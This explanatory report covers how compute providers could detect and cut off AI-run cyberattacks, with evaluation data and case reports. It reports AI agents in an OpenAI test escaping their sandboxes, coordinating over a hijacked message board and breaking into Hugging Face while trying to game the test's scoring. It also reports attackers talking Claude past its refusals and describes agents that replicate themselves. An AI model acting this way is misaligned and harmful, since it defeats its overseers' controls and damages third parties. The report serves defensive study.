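A provider could also check whether a machine is doing only the work its user has declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on a single H200 GPU. The monitor learned the electrical pattern of the permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating text), then raised an alarm at anything unfamiliar. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among the inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8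 hours.

An attacker who rents a GPU and truthfully declares "inference" would pass this test. The test looks more useful for detecting hijacked machines. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the permitted patterns, the monitor flagged every sample of it, which suggests that the monitor could also detect a model running on a machine that should be idle. But the monitor depends on clean recordings of the permitted work. In one test, it completely missed one form of hidden training after 90 seconds of training were slipped into about 28 minutes of recordings, and no alarm revealed the fault. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, with 168 million weights.

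Providers could also require customers to prove what they run. Some recent chips have a sealed area that keeps code and data private but can be used to prove certain facts about them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, describes how this could let customers prove specific aspects of a job to a provider. A customer might prove that a misuse filter checks everything the model writes. This would stop an attacker only if the provider turned away customers who offered no proof, and few providers would want to do that while their competitors still accepted them.

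### Unusual use of a familiar account

Anomaly detection compares an account's current activity with its past activity. If a company has only ever rented web servers and its account suddenly starts eight GPUs at night in a region it has never used, the provider has reason to contact the company. The method suits stolen accounts, and the provider doesn't have to judge whether the new job is malicious, because it can ask the account's owner whether they started it.

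Comparing an account's current use with its past use works much less well when the thief's use is small relative to the owner's. Eight extra GPUs are only a 2% increase for a company that already runs 400. A patient attacker can also learn the owner's habits and stay within them. A new account has no history, so the provider can only compare it with other new customers, whose habits vary widely.

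Decoys avoid some of these difficulties. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI-run attacks, recommend honeypots, which are fake systems that defenders set up to attract and study attackers. They suggest that cloud companies could build convincing imitations of computing environments to attract AI agents. Amazon's cloud business already runs a large honeypot network called MadPot. A company can also leave a false password or access key where a thief would look. Nobody has an honest reason to use it, so a single attempt justifies an alarm. However, a decoy catches only the attackers who find it.

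### From a warning to a shutdown

Most of these signals give a provider little more than grounds for suspicion, so it makes sense to begin with measures that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Heim and colleagues compare this to a bank that holds a payment while it investigates. A provider might first reduce a customer's computing power, then stop the job or close the account once it has better evidence.

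| Measure | What it does to the attack | Who else it may affect | How the attacker may recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a password or access key | Blocks new use of that credential | The owner, if the credential was stolen | Uses another credential |
| Throttle the GPUs | Slows the agent | Honest users of the same account | Waits, or adds another source |
| Stop the job or close the account | Ends inference on that account | The account's owner and their customers | Opens or steals another account |
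| Cut the network or power | Stops every machine on that connection | Other customers on the same equipment | Restarts from a copy elsewhere |

Suspending a stolen key is quick and affects only that key, but it may not stop the attack. A thief with enough access can create more keys or start machines that keep running after the first key stops working. The provider has to look for these too, rather than wait for someone to report them.

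A provider can delay an attack by throttling the model. If it cuts the model to a tenth of its speed, an attack that would have needed eight hours of inference needs 80. The provider can use the extra time to contact the account's owner and collect evidence, while the attacker may assume the server is busy. Closing the account at once would alert the attacker, who might then move to a source of compute that nobody is watching. But a throttled agent is still attacking someone, and a provider that knows this can hardly justify waiting long.

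Cutting power or the network is the last resort, and may be necessary if the attacker controls the software that the provider would normally use to stop the job. Turning off a switch that serves one machine harms nobody else, but turning off one that serves a whole row could also take down a hospital's booking system. The weights remain on disk, so somebody has to keep the machine isolated when the power returns.

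Cutting off an attacker's AI can be very fast once the provider knows which job to stop. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that acts every five seconds could take up to seven more actions in that time. But the figure applies to OpenAI's own jobs, and the company already knows what those are and where they run. A GPU rental firm that receives a complaint from a victim would first have to work out which of its customers is responsible, if any.

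The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order. Before that, the provider has to notice the attack, find the account and decide to act. If those steps take six hours, the 35 seconds make up less than 0.2% of the total time to cut-off. Most providers would therefore gain more from detecting attacks faster and giving staff clear authority to act at any hour than from speeding up the cut-off itself.

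### Large clouds and small ones

Providers differ in how well they could do all this, but small firms have data too. The small and large providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed often already used detailed measurements of their machines to improve their services. Classifying workloads may even be easier for a small firm, because it tends to offer only a few hardware configurations.

Large cloud providers have more staff and experience than small ones. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have all published research on the jobs that run in their data centres, and only a company of Amazon's size could run something like MadPot. A firm with a few dozen employees may have nobody on duty at night to read an alert. It also has more to lose from a false accusation, since a single large customer may account for much of its income. Rahman and Tajdari observe that a provider would probably set a classifier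 to raise fewer alarms than a regulator would choose, to avoid flagging honest customers.

Some sellers ask for less proof of identity. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase has a payment system, x402, that lets AI agents buy inference with digital currency and without a bank account. Hyperbolic, a compute marketplace that accepts these payments, has advertised hundreds of H100 GPUs. That is very few compared with the largest clouds, but it would fill dozens of eight-GPU servers.

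Reselling also weakens oversight. When one cloud rents capacity from another and resells it, the reseller knows who the customer is, while the hardware's owner can measure the machine's activity. Neither may have enough information to become suspicious, and the owner can't close the customer's account because it is with the reseller.

### When no provider sees the whole attack

A capable attacker can exploit these gaps. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers already divide their work among different models and companies. They cite an intrusion into Mexican government and water systems, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers combined models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One supplier may see only requests for help with a piece of code, while another sees only a list of addresses to sort.

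Their first remedy is an agent identifier, a lasting digital credential that an AI agent presents to every service it contacts. It would carry a unique number and describe the agent, including its model, its permissions and the organisation responsible for it. A trusted registry would issue the credentials, confirm they are genuine and cancel them if needed.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital's agent that submits claims to an insurer. The insurer checks the agent's credential with the registry and lets it in. Partway through, the agent asks for a patient's old insurance records, which its permissions don't cover. The insurer blocks it, warns other healthcare organisations and contacts the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt has hijacked the agent. Without the credential, the insurer might have seen only some odd requests from an unknown program.

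A credential could help with compute control by letting the victim trace an attack to the machine running the model, which the victim's logs normally can't do. If the credential also identified the company hosting the agent, the victim would know whom to ask to shut it down.

But an attacker who hosts the model has no reason to attach a credential. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that most such agents will go unidentified, and that attackers may steal credentials or change them often. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser can also pass for a person. Credentials would mainly help indirectly. If most legitimate agents carried them, the rest would be a smaller group that deserves closer attention. That requires wide adoption, and several incompatible standards are already competing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend starting with critical infrastructure, particularly finance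 and healthcare, where regulators could require the credentials.

The second remedy is to share warnings. AI companies already publish accounts of attacks that used their models, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues find these slow and inconsistent. The accounts often name a product but omit its version and how the attacker got around its safeguards. Under the proposed standard, companies would report the exact model, the software around it and how much of the attack the AI carried out. They would prioritize the attacker's methods and choice of tools over internet addresses, which an agent can replace in seconds. A weakness of public warnings is that an attacker's agent can read them too.

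Some information is too sensitive to publish or must be shared faster than a report allows. For such cases, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an industry-led Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which AI developers, cloud companies and other suppliers would pool their signals and coordinate their responses. Suppose an AI company bans an account for writing break-in tools, and the same payment card was used to rent a GPU server elsewhere the day before. The rental alone would not alarm the firm that provided the server, but through the exchange it could learn of the ban and investigate the customer before the attack resumed.

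Pooling also makes modest detection more valuable. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling by Lohn in which small improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success, because each new attempt is another chance to be caught. If defenders detect each attempt with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all go undetected is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten attempts, an attacker who faces a 5% chance of detection each time has a 60% chance of never being caught, which falls to 11% if the chance of detection rises to 20%.

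An attacker who has to keep replacing lost accounts makes many such attempts. But unless providers share information, an attacker caught by one loses only that account and can start afresh with the next. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they are not if the providers' detection methods share the same weakness. The exchange would most need information from small GPU firms and loosely run marketplaces, but these have the fewest staff to take part. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the work and expertise involved keep many organisations out of existing threat-sharing schemes.

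## Controlled tests: how much inference attacks use and whether agents can obtain it

Quotas and fast cut-offs stop an attack only if it needs more inference than the attacker can get before losing access. Evaluators measure how much an attack needs by having AI models attack simulated networks and counting the tokens the models use. Evaluators also test whether an agent could obtain the computing power by itself.

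### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

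No model had finished the range before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then finished three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished six of ten. The newer version also finished three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an industrial-systems range that no model had solved before.

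Open-weight models do worse, but one has now finished too. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model averaged 17 steps and finished one attempt in ten. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished six and seven attempts. No model had finished until about three months earlier.

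The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company's network. It has no active defenders or the usual defensive tools, and AISI built in a route to the goal. The model also isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. An agent that had to avoid detection would probably need more tokens, because it would have to plan each action more carefully and might have to start again if it was caught.

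AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested them without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a median cost per success of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, over 12 runs, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, over 11 runs. The best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

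Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after the initial break-in. Even so, the best run gives some idea of how quickly a provider must act, since one that took six hours to find and close the attacker's account would have been too late.

### How success depends on the token budget

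These results depend heavily on how many tokens the evaluators allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, an AI security company. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns of the agent's loop, on separate sets of hacking tasks. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

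success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds about *b* percentage points. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. Mild rationing would therefore achieve little on tasks like these. If defenders could cut an attacker's budget from 50 million tokens to 25 million, the success rate would fall only to about 25%. Cutting it to 5 million would lower the rate to about 12%.

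Some tasks need a minimum amount of inference, which averages don't show. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

That minimum rises with the length of the task. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens needed grew as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Roughly, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The variation around this trend is large, and AISI has tested the trend only on hacking and software tasks.

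A shortage of compute should therefore hinder long campaigns most. AISI estimates that with a budget of 50 million tokens, the leading models can complete hacking tasks with 80% reliability if the tasks would take an expert up to about 14 hours. With 2.5 million tokens, that limit falls to about two hours. But newer models get more done with few tokens. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in the set on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, although AISI estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours.

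A test's token budget also differs from an account limit, because an attacker can continue one attack across several accounts. An attacker who keeps a copy of the agent's record could use 10 million tokens on each of ten stolen accounts, for a total of 100 million. Account limits reduce an attack's budget only when the attacker runs short of accounts.

### What a successful attack costs

An attacker also pays for attempts that fail. Irregular has proposed a measure that includes them:

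cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

With a small token budget this cost is high, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who wants to save money would stop each attempt near the budget where this cost is lowest. AISI's attempts at up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's attempts cost, on average, from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

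| What the money buys | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
| One attempt at The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 |
| One attempt at The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 |
| One success on Zero Energy (median) | GPT-6 Astra | $429 |
| One success on Zero Energy (median) | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 |

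AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calculated the costs for The Last Ones from the developers' advertised prices. These are costs per attempt, and a low one doesn't help an attacker if the model never finishes. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11 of 32, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. If a model cost $46 an attempt and succeeded one time in ten, each success would cost $460, nearly three times the cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on a harder range.

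Open-weight models are far cheaper than closed ones on short tasks that both can do reliably. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured how much extra spending helps attackers and defenders. The attack tasks were 39 challenges from hacking competitions. The defence tasks were 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection, which the models had to answer by searching a company's security logs. Each model attempted every task three times.

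The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% of the attack challenges when Kassianik and colleagues counted only successes that cost at most 80 cents, and 86% when they raised the limit to $2.10. The additional successes cost about $4.60 each, while those under the lower limit cost $1.03 on average. On the defensive questions, choosing searches well helped, but doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the model's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

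If that difference held generally, a shortage of compute would hurt attackers more than defenders. But the direct comparison covers only one model and one old, public set of defensive questions, and some models could answer a substantial number of those questions without looking at the logs. Defenders also search their own software for weaknesses, which is much the same work as attacking it and probably benefits similarly from extra inference.

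The same tests show how well a supplier can block attacks made through its own API. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none and solved challenges for about $1.45 each at the higher limit. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking a network. On tasks of this size, an attacker blocked by the leading APIs loses very little by switching to an open-weight model.

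### From tokens to rented GPUs

API prices don't show how much hardware an attacker would need to run a model independently. Kimi K3 is a useful example because it is a recent open-weight model that has finished The Last Ones. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for any one token. All 2.8 trillion have to be in memory because the model uses different weights for different tokens.

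The calculation below estimates how many GPU-hours one attempt at the range uses. A GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour. The utilisation and rental price are illustrative round figures.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Tokens read and written in one attempt | 100 million |
| Weights used per token | 104 billion |
| Operations per weight used | 2 |
| Memory per weight | Half a byte, or 1,400 GB in total |
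| Chip | H100, with 80 GB of memory and a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 10% |
| Rental price | $3 per H100 per hour |

The weights need at least 18 H100s. As companies usually rent these out in servers of eight, the attacker needs three servers, or 24 chips. The rest is arithmetic:

100 million × 104 billion × 2 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

2.1 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.1) ≈ 208,000 GPU-seconds ≈ 58 GPU-hours

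The 24 chips would finish one attempt in about 2.4 hours, for about $170. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so a success would take about 580 GPU-hours on average, or a day on three servers, and cost about $1,700.

The true figure could be several times higher or lower. An attacker pays for the servers even while the model waits for a scan to finish. If one agent occupied all 24 chips for ten hours, the attempt would use 240 GPU-hours and cost $720. Running several agents on the same servers would make use of the idle time. The calculation also leaves out what operators save by storing intermediate results. Utilisation of 20% instead of 10% would halve the GPU-hours, and storing each weight in a full byte would raise the number of servers from three to five.

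The cost is small, but providers could use the memory requirement to restrict attackers. Servers that share one copy of a model have to exchange data for every token, so an attacker can't easily rent the three servers from different companies. If a provider limited new accounts to one eight-GPU server, a new customer renting H100s couldn't run Kimi K3. This limit may not work for long, because newer chips have more memory. One server with eight of Nvidia's B300s, which have 288 GB each, could hold the whole model.

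Ee and colleagues estimate that the first fully autonomous system might need tens to hundreds of H100s. One copy of Kimi K3 would need 24 chips, which is at the lower end of that range, and ten copies would need 240. Their estimate is for a system that runs many agents at once for weeks or months, while The Last Ones is a single intrusion. At $3 an hour each, 300 H100s would cost about $650,000 for 30 days, within the budget of up to $1 million that Ee and colleagues assume. An operation of that size would be much easier to notice than three servers rented for a day.

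### Why attacks need less compute each year

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months for models it tested in 2026, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It warns that the narrower gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

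Irregular has since found that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the multi-stage attacks in its CyScenarioBench tests, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. But Kimi K3 solved none of Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due more to difficulty keeping a long operation on course than to a lack of hacking knowledge.

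Models that fit on a gaming card lag further behind. Ee and colleagues report a lag of six to twelve months. If that lag applied to hacking, a gaming card could run a model as capable as the first Mythos Preview sometime between October 2026 and April 2027. Matching its ability to attack whole networks will probably take longer, because the record of a long attack also takes up memory and small models are less reliable over many steps.

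Prices are falling even faster. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $168 success on Zero Energy would cost about $13 after a year and $1 after two. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was already 61% lower than its predecessor's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports substantially cheaper successful runs on real software and hardware, even with identical prices per token. However, most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and the model solved none in the top tier.

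Prices can fall without reducing the hardware an attack needs, because chips improve or sellers accept smaller profits. Neither change reduces the memory a model's weights take up. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind a given capability falls more slowly than prices, by a factor of two to three a year. If the hardware requirement fell only at that rate, an attack that needs 24 H100s today would need 8 to 12 in a year, which would still fit in one or two servers.

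Attackers can also replace inference with better software. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Leading models of the time could not carry out the attacks with existing prompting methods. Singer and colleagues then added Incalmo, software that translates a model's request for a general action, such as scanning a network, into detailed commands. With Incalmo, models achieved at least some of their goals in nine of the ten networks, and smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 achieved all their goals in five.

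Those smaller models outperformed larger ones that lacked Incalmo, so an attacker with good tools may not need the best model or the hardware to run it. But somebody has to build the tools, and the tools can only translate the kinds of action their makers planned for, so they should help most in attacks that resemble earlier ones.

### Whether an agent can obtain compute by itself

In the range tests, the evaluators supplied the inference. The models on Zero Energy had no internet access, so they couldn't try to rent a server. An agent that is good at taking over networks may still be unable to open an account with a cloud provider.

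Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that cover what an agent would have to do to copy itself without help: obtain money and computing power, copy a model's weights, start a new copy and keep it running. They tested five leading models of the time and judged that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself, though models were quickly getting better at all of these steps.

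The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it passed that mark in nine. Results varied by type of task:

| Type of task | What the models could do | Where they struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Start machines at cloud providers | Passing identity checks |
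| Copying model weights | Copy them past simple security | Stronger security |
| Starting new copies | Write programs that spread themselves | Robust deployment of a working agent |
| Keeping copies running | Some parts of the work | Lasting operation without help |

The pass mark is lenient for tasks that involve a real company. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 7%. Failed attempts have no consequences in a test, but a cloud provider could link nine failed identity checks to the same applicant and refuse the tenth attempt.

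Identity checks were therefore a real obstacle for these models in 2025, but mainly for an agent acting entirely alone. A criminal could pass the check in person or pay someone else to pass it, then hand the account to the agent. The failures matter more for defending against an agent that has escaped its operator's control than for the ordinary case of a person using AI to attack someone.

In the 2026 replication tests, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* and by Guan and colleagues, agents got new machines by breaking into them, so they didn't have to pass the identity check. An agent that can do this needs a badly protected machine with enough memory, but not a payment card or forged passport.

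That last condition limits which models can spread this way. A copy of Kimi K3 would need 1,400 GB of free memory on connected AI chips, and copying its weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three hours. Few companies have such hardware. A worm can spread more widely by using a small model, or by letting many machines share a few captured GPUs, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. But a small model would be less capable, and if the worm relied on shared GPUs, defenders would have fewer machines to find and shut down.

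In one test on real systems, AISI had AI agents look for weaknesses in its own computing environment. One model, using less than £150 worth of tokens, found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data and running jobs. AISI has since fixed the fault. Cloud companies depend on the same kind of separation between customers, so the finding suggests that an agent with one legitimate account might sometimes be able to reach other customers' computing power. It doesn't show how often cloud companies make such mistakes or how soon they would notice the intruder.

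Compute could be harder or easier to get from real providers than in tests. A provider can change its checks after an attack or have no spare GPUs at the time. But an agent that fails a strict check in a test could succeed with a seller that requires very little proof of identity, so a low pass rate is weak evidence that the agent would fail with the least strict provider an attacker might find.

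These tests also don't measure how long an agent could keep the compute it obtained. That depends on whether the machine's owner or provider notices the attacker and acts, and a test can't show this if its simulated provider never investigates its customers.

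## Case reports: whose computers ran the AI and what stopped it

Tests leave out the people who might intervene in a real attack, such as a developer who reads suspicious requests or an administrator who finds a strange program on a server. Reports of real attacks can show whether any of them did, and how quickly. The questions for each case are which model the attacker used, whose computers ran it, who could see it, how long the attacker kept it, what ended the attack and whether the attacker came back. Most reports cover only a few of these, because their main purpose is to warn other companies about break-in methods, and where the attacker's model ran matters little for that.

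### Attackers who used a hosted model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a largely automated spying campaign, which it named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. They used Anthropic's model, Claude, through the company's own service, so Anthropic could read every scan result and command that passed through it. They hid their purpose for a while by giving Claude small, separate tasks and telling it that the work was authorised security testing.

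Anthropic said it spent about ten days after detection working out how far the campaign extended, and banned accounts as it found them. The time to cut-off starts with the attackers' first use of Claude, so it was longer than that for any account that was already active at detection and stayed open until the end. In ten days, an agent that needed 5 hours 18 minutes for each network, as in the best run on Zero Energy in AISI's tests, could get through 45 networks. It is not known whether the group returned with new accounts or another model.

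Gambit Security, an outside Israeli firm, discovered the breaches of Mexican government bodies. It recovered records of the attacker's conversations with Claude and published its findings in February 2026. The attacker had started in December 2025, using Claude for much of the intrusion and OpenAI's GPT models for extra help. Claude refused some early requests, but the attacker got past these refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security research. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's findings, and OpenAI also banned accounts. By then the attacker had been active for at least a month and had stolen a large amount of data.

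Each developer could have read its share of this attack as it happened, but neither cut the attacker off in time to protect the victims. Because the attacker split the work between the two developers, a ban by one would still have left the attacker with access to the other's models.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LAMEHUG, malware that it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian state hacking group APT28. The attackers emailed it to Ukrainian officials. Once running, it sent prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model hosted through Hugging Face, and the model returned commands for collecting information and documents from the computer. The model was far too large for an email attachment, so the attackers sent only the small program and relied on the hosted model.

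In principle, the host could have disabled every copy of LAMEHUG by refusing its requests. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne counted 284 Hugging Face access keys in the malware, so the attackers had prepared to lose some. Even refusing every request would have had little lasting effect, because the requests were fixed in advance. The attackers could have sent them to the model once, saved the commands it returned and put those in the malware instead. An agent, by contrast, needs a model during the attack because it has to respond to whatever it finds.

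### Attacks with no known source of compute

Even the responders may not know where the model runs when the attacker doesn't use a closely watched API. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack that the Israeli security company Sygnia investigated. A lone attacker exploited weaknesses in an internet-facing application to get an access key to a company's account with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The attacker then used AI to search for more passwords, install backdoors, copy databases and disrupt services, all at the same time, to extort money. Sygnia estimated that the 72-hour attack would have taken weeks without AI.

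Muncaster names neither the model nor the company whose hardware ran it. AWS hosted the victim but not necessarily the attacker's AI, although other attackers have run AI inside the clouds they breached. Sygnia's containment advice covers only steps a victim can take without knowing anything about the attacker's compute: restricting who can manage the cloud account, limiting outgoing connections and dividing up the network. Any supplier that held the attacker's AI account would have had less than three days to find and close it, so a response as slow as the one to GTG-1002 would have come after the attack was over.

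ARTEX, an agentic framework for penetration testing, shows the difficulty on a larger scale. Penetration testing is the authorised practice of attacking a company's systems to find weaknesses, and a framework is the program around the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks for highly automated intrusions. The same team reported further cases in November. Arghire writes in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) that both state-backed groups and criminals are adopting multi-agent systems to speed up their intrusions.

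ARTEX's developer withdrew the tool on October 8, 2026. In late November the FBI warned that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, so criminals who ran it risked being hacked themselves. Each copy still needs inference, which a supplier could cut off if it recognised the user, but ARTEX's many users don't all rely on the same model or compute supplier.

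### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

The most detailed public record of an AI-run attack concerns Hugging Face, whose service LAMEHUG had used for inference a year earlier. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without a human directing them. The agents ran OpenAI's models on computing power that OpenAI controlled, so the case shows whether the owner of an AI system notices when its own machines attack someone else.

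OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests.

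The sandboxes could fetch software from an internal store called Artifactory, which had an internet connection. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to get online and also used it as a message board. Staff of METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, later examined the agents' transcripts and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

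The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks and looked for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI (2026) initially said the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

On July 9, agents took over a container (a walled-off section of a server) belonging to a customer of the compute provider Modal. The customer had left the container open to the public, and Modal's own platform was not breached (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agents used the container as a base for the main attack. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on July 11 and in under 13 hours had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied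 four private collections of source code.

Forlini reports about 17,600 actions in total, most of which failed. Spread evenly over the five days from July 9 to July 13, that would be one action about every 25 seconds. The agents could keep trying despite these failures because OpenAI's hardware kept supplying inference.

The three machines in an AI-run attack are also unusually easy to tell apart in this case. OpenAI's hardware ran the models, the container at Modal relayed much of the traffic, and Hugging Face was the victim. Modal rents out AI compute, but the agents did not need its GPUs, so if Modal had shut down the container, they would have lost a useful base but still had their inference.

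### The victim found the attack before the owner did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" through AI-assisted monitoring. That was probably two or three days after the agents' first command. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It later added an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Because the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, this change suggests that responders did not get to the first warnings right away.

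Hugging Face saw thousands of actions from short-lived sandboxes and commands passed through public websites. It could tell that agents were behind the attack, but not whose they were or whether they used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also analysed the evidence on its own infrastructure with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because the safeguards on hosted models had blocked the work. Neither step affected the machines running the attackers' models.

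The two companies connected their break-ins almost by accident. On July 17 OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion there had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating a break-in on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

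An earlier clue was the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service, which OpenAI reports also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. A standing channel between AI companies and attack victims, like the exchange Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose, might have let the two companies combine their evidence sooner.

### When OpenAI noticed and what stopped the inference

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening. The table follows OpenAI's own chronology.

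| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw or did | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Training of research models continued |
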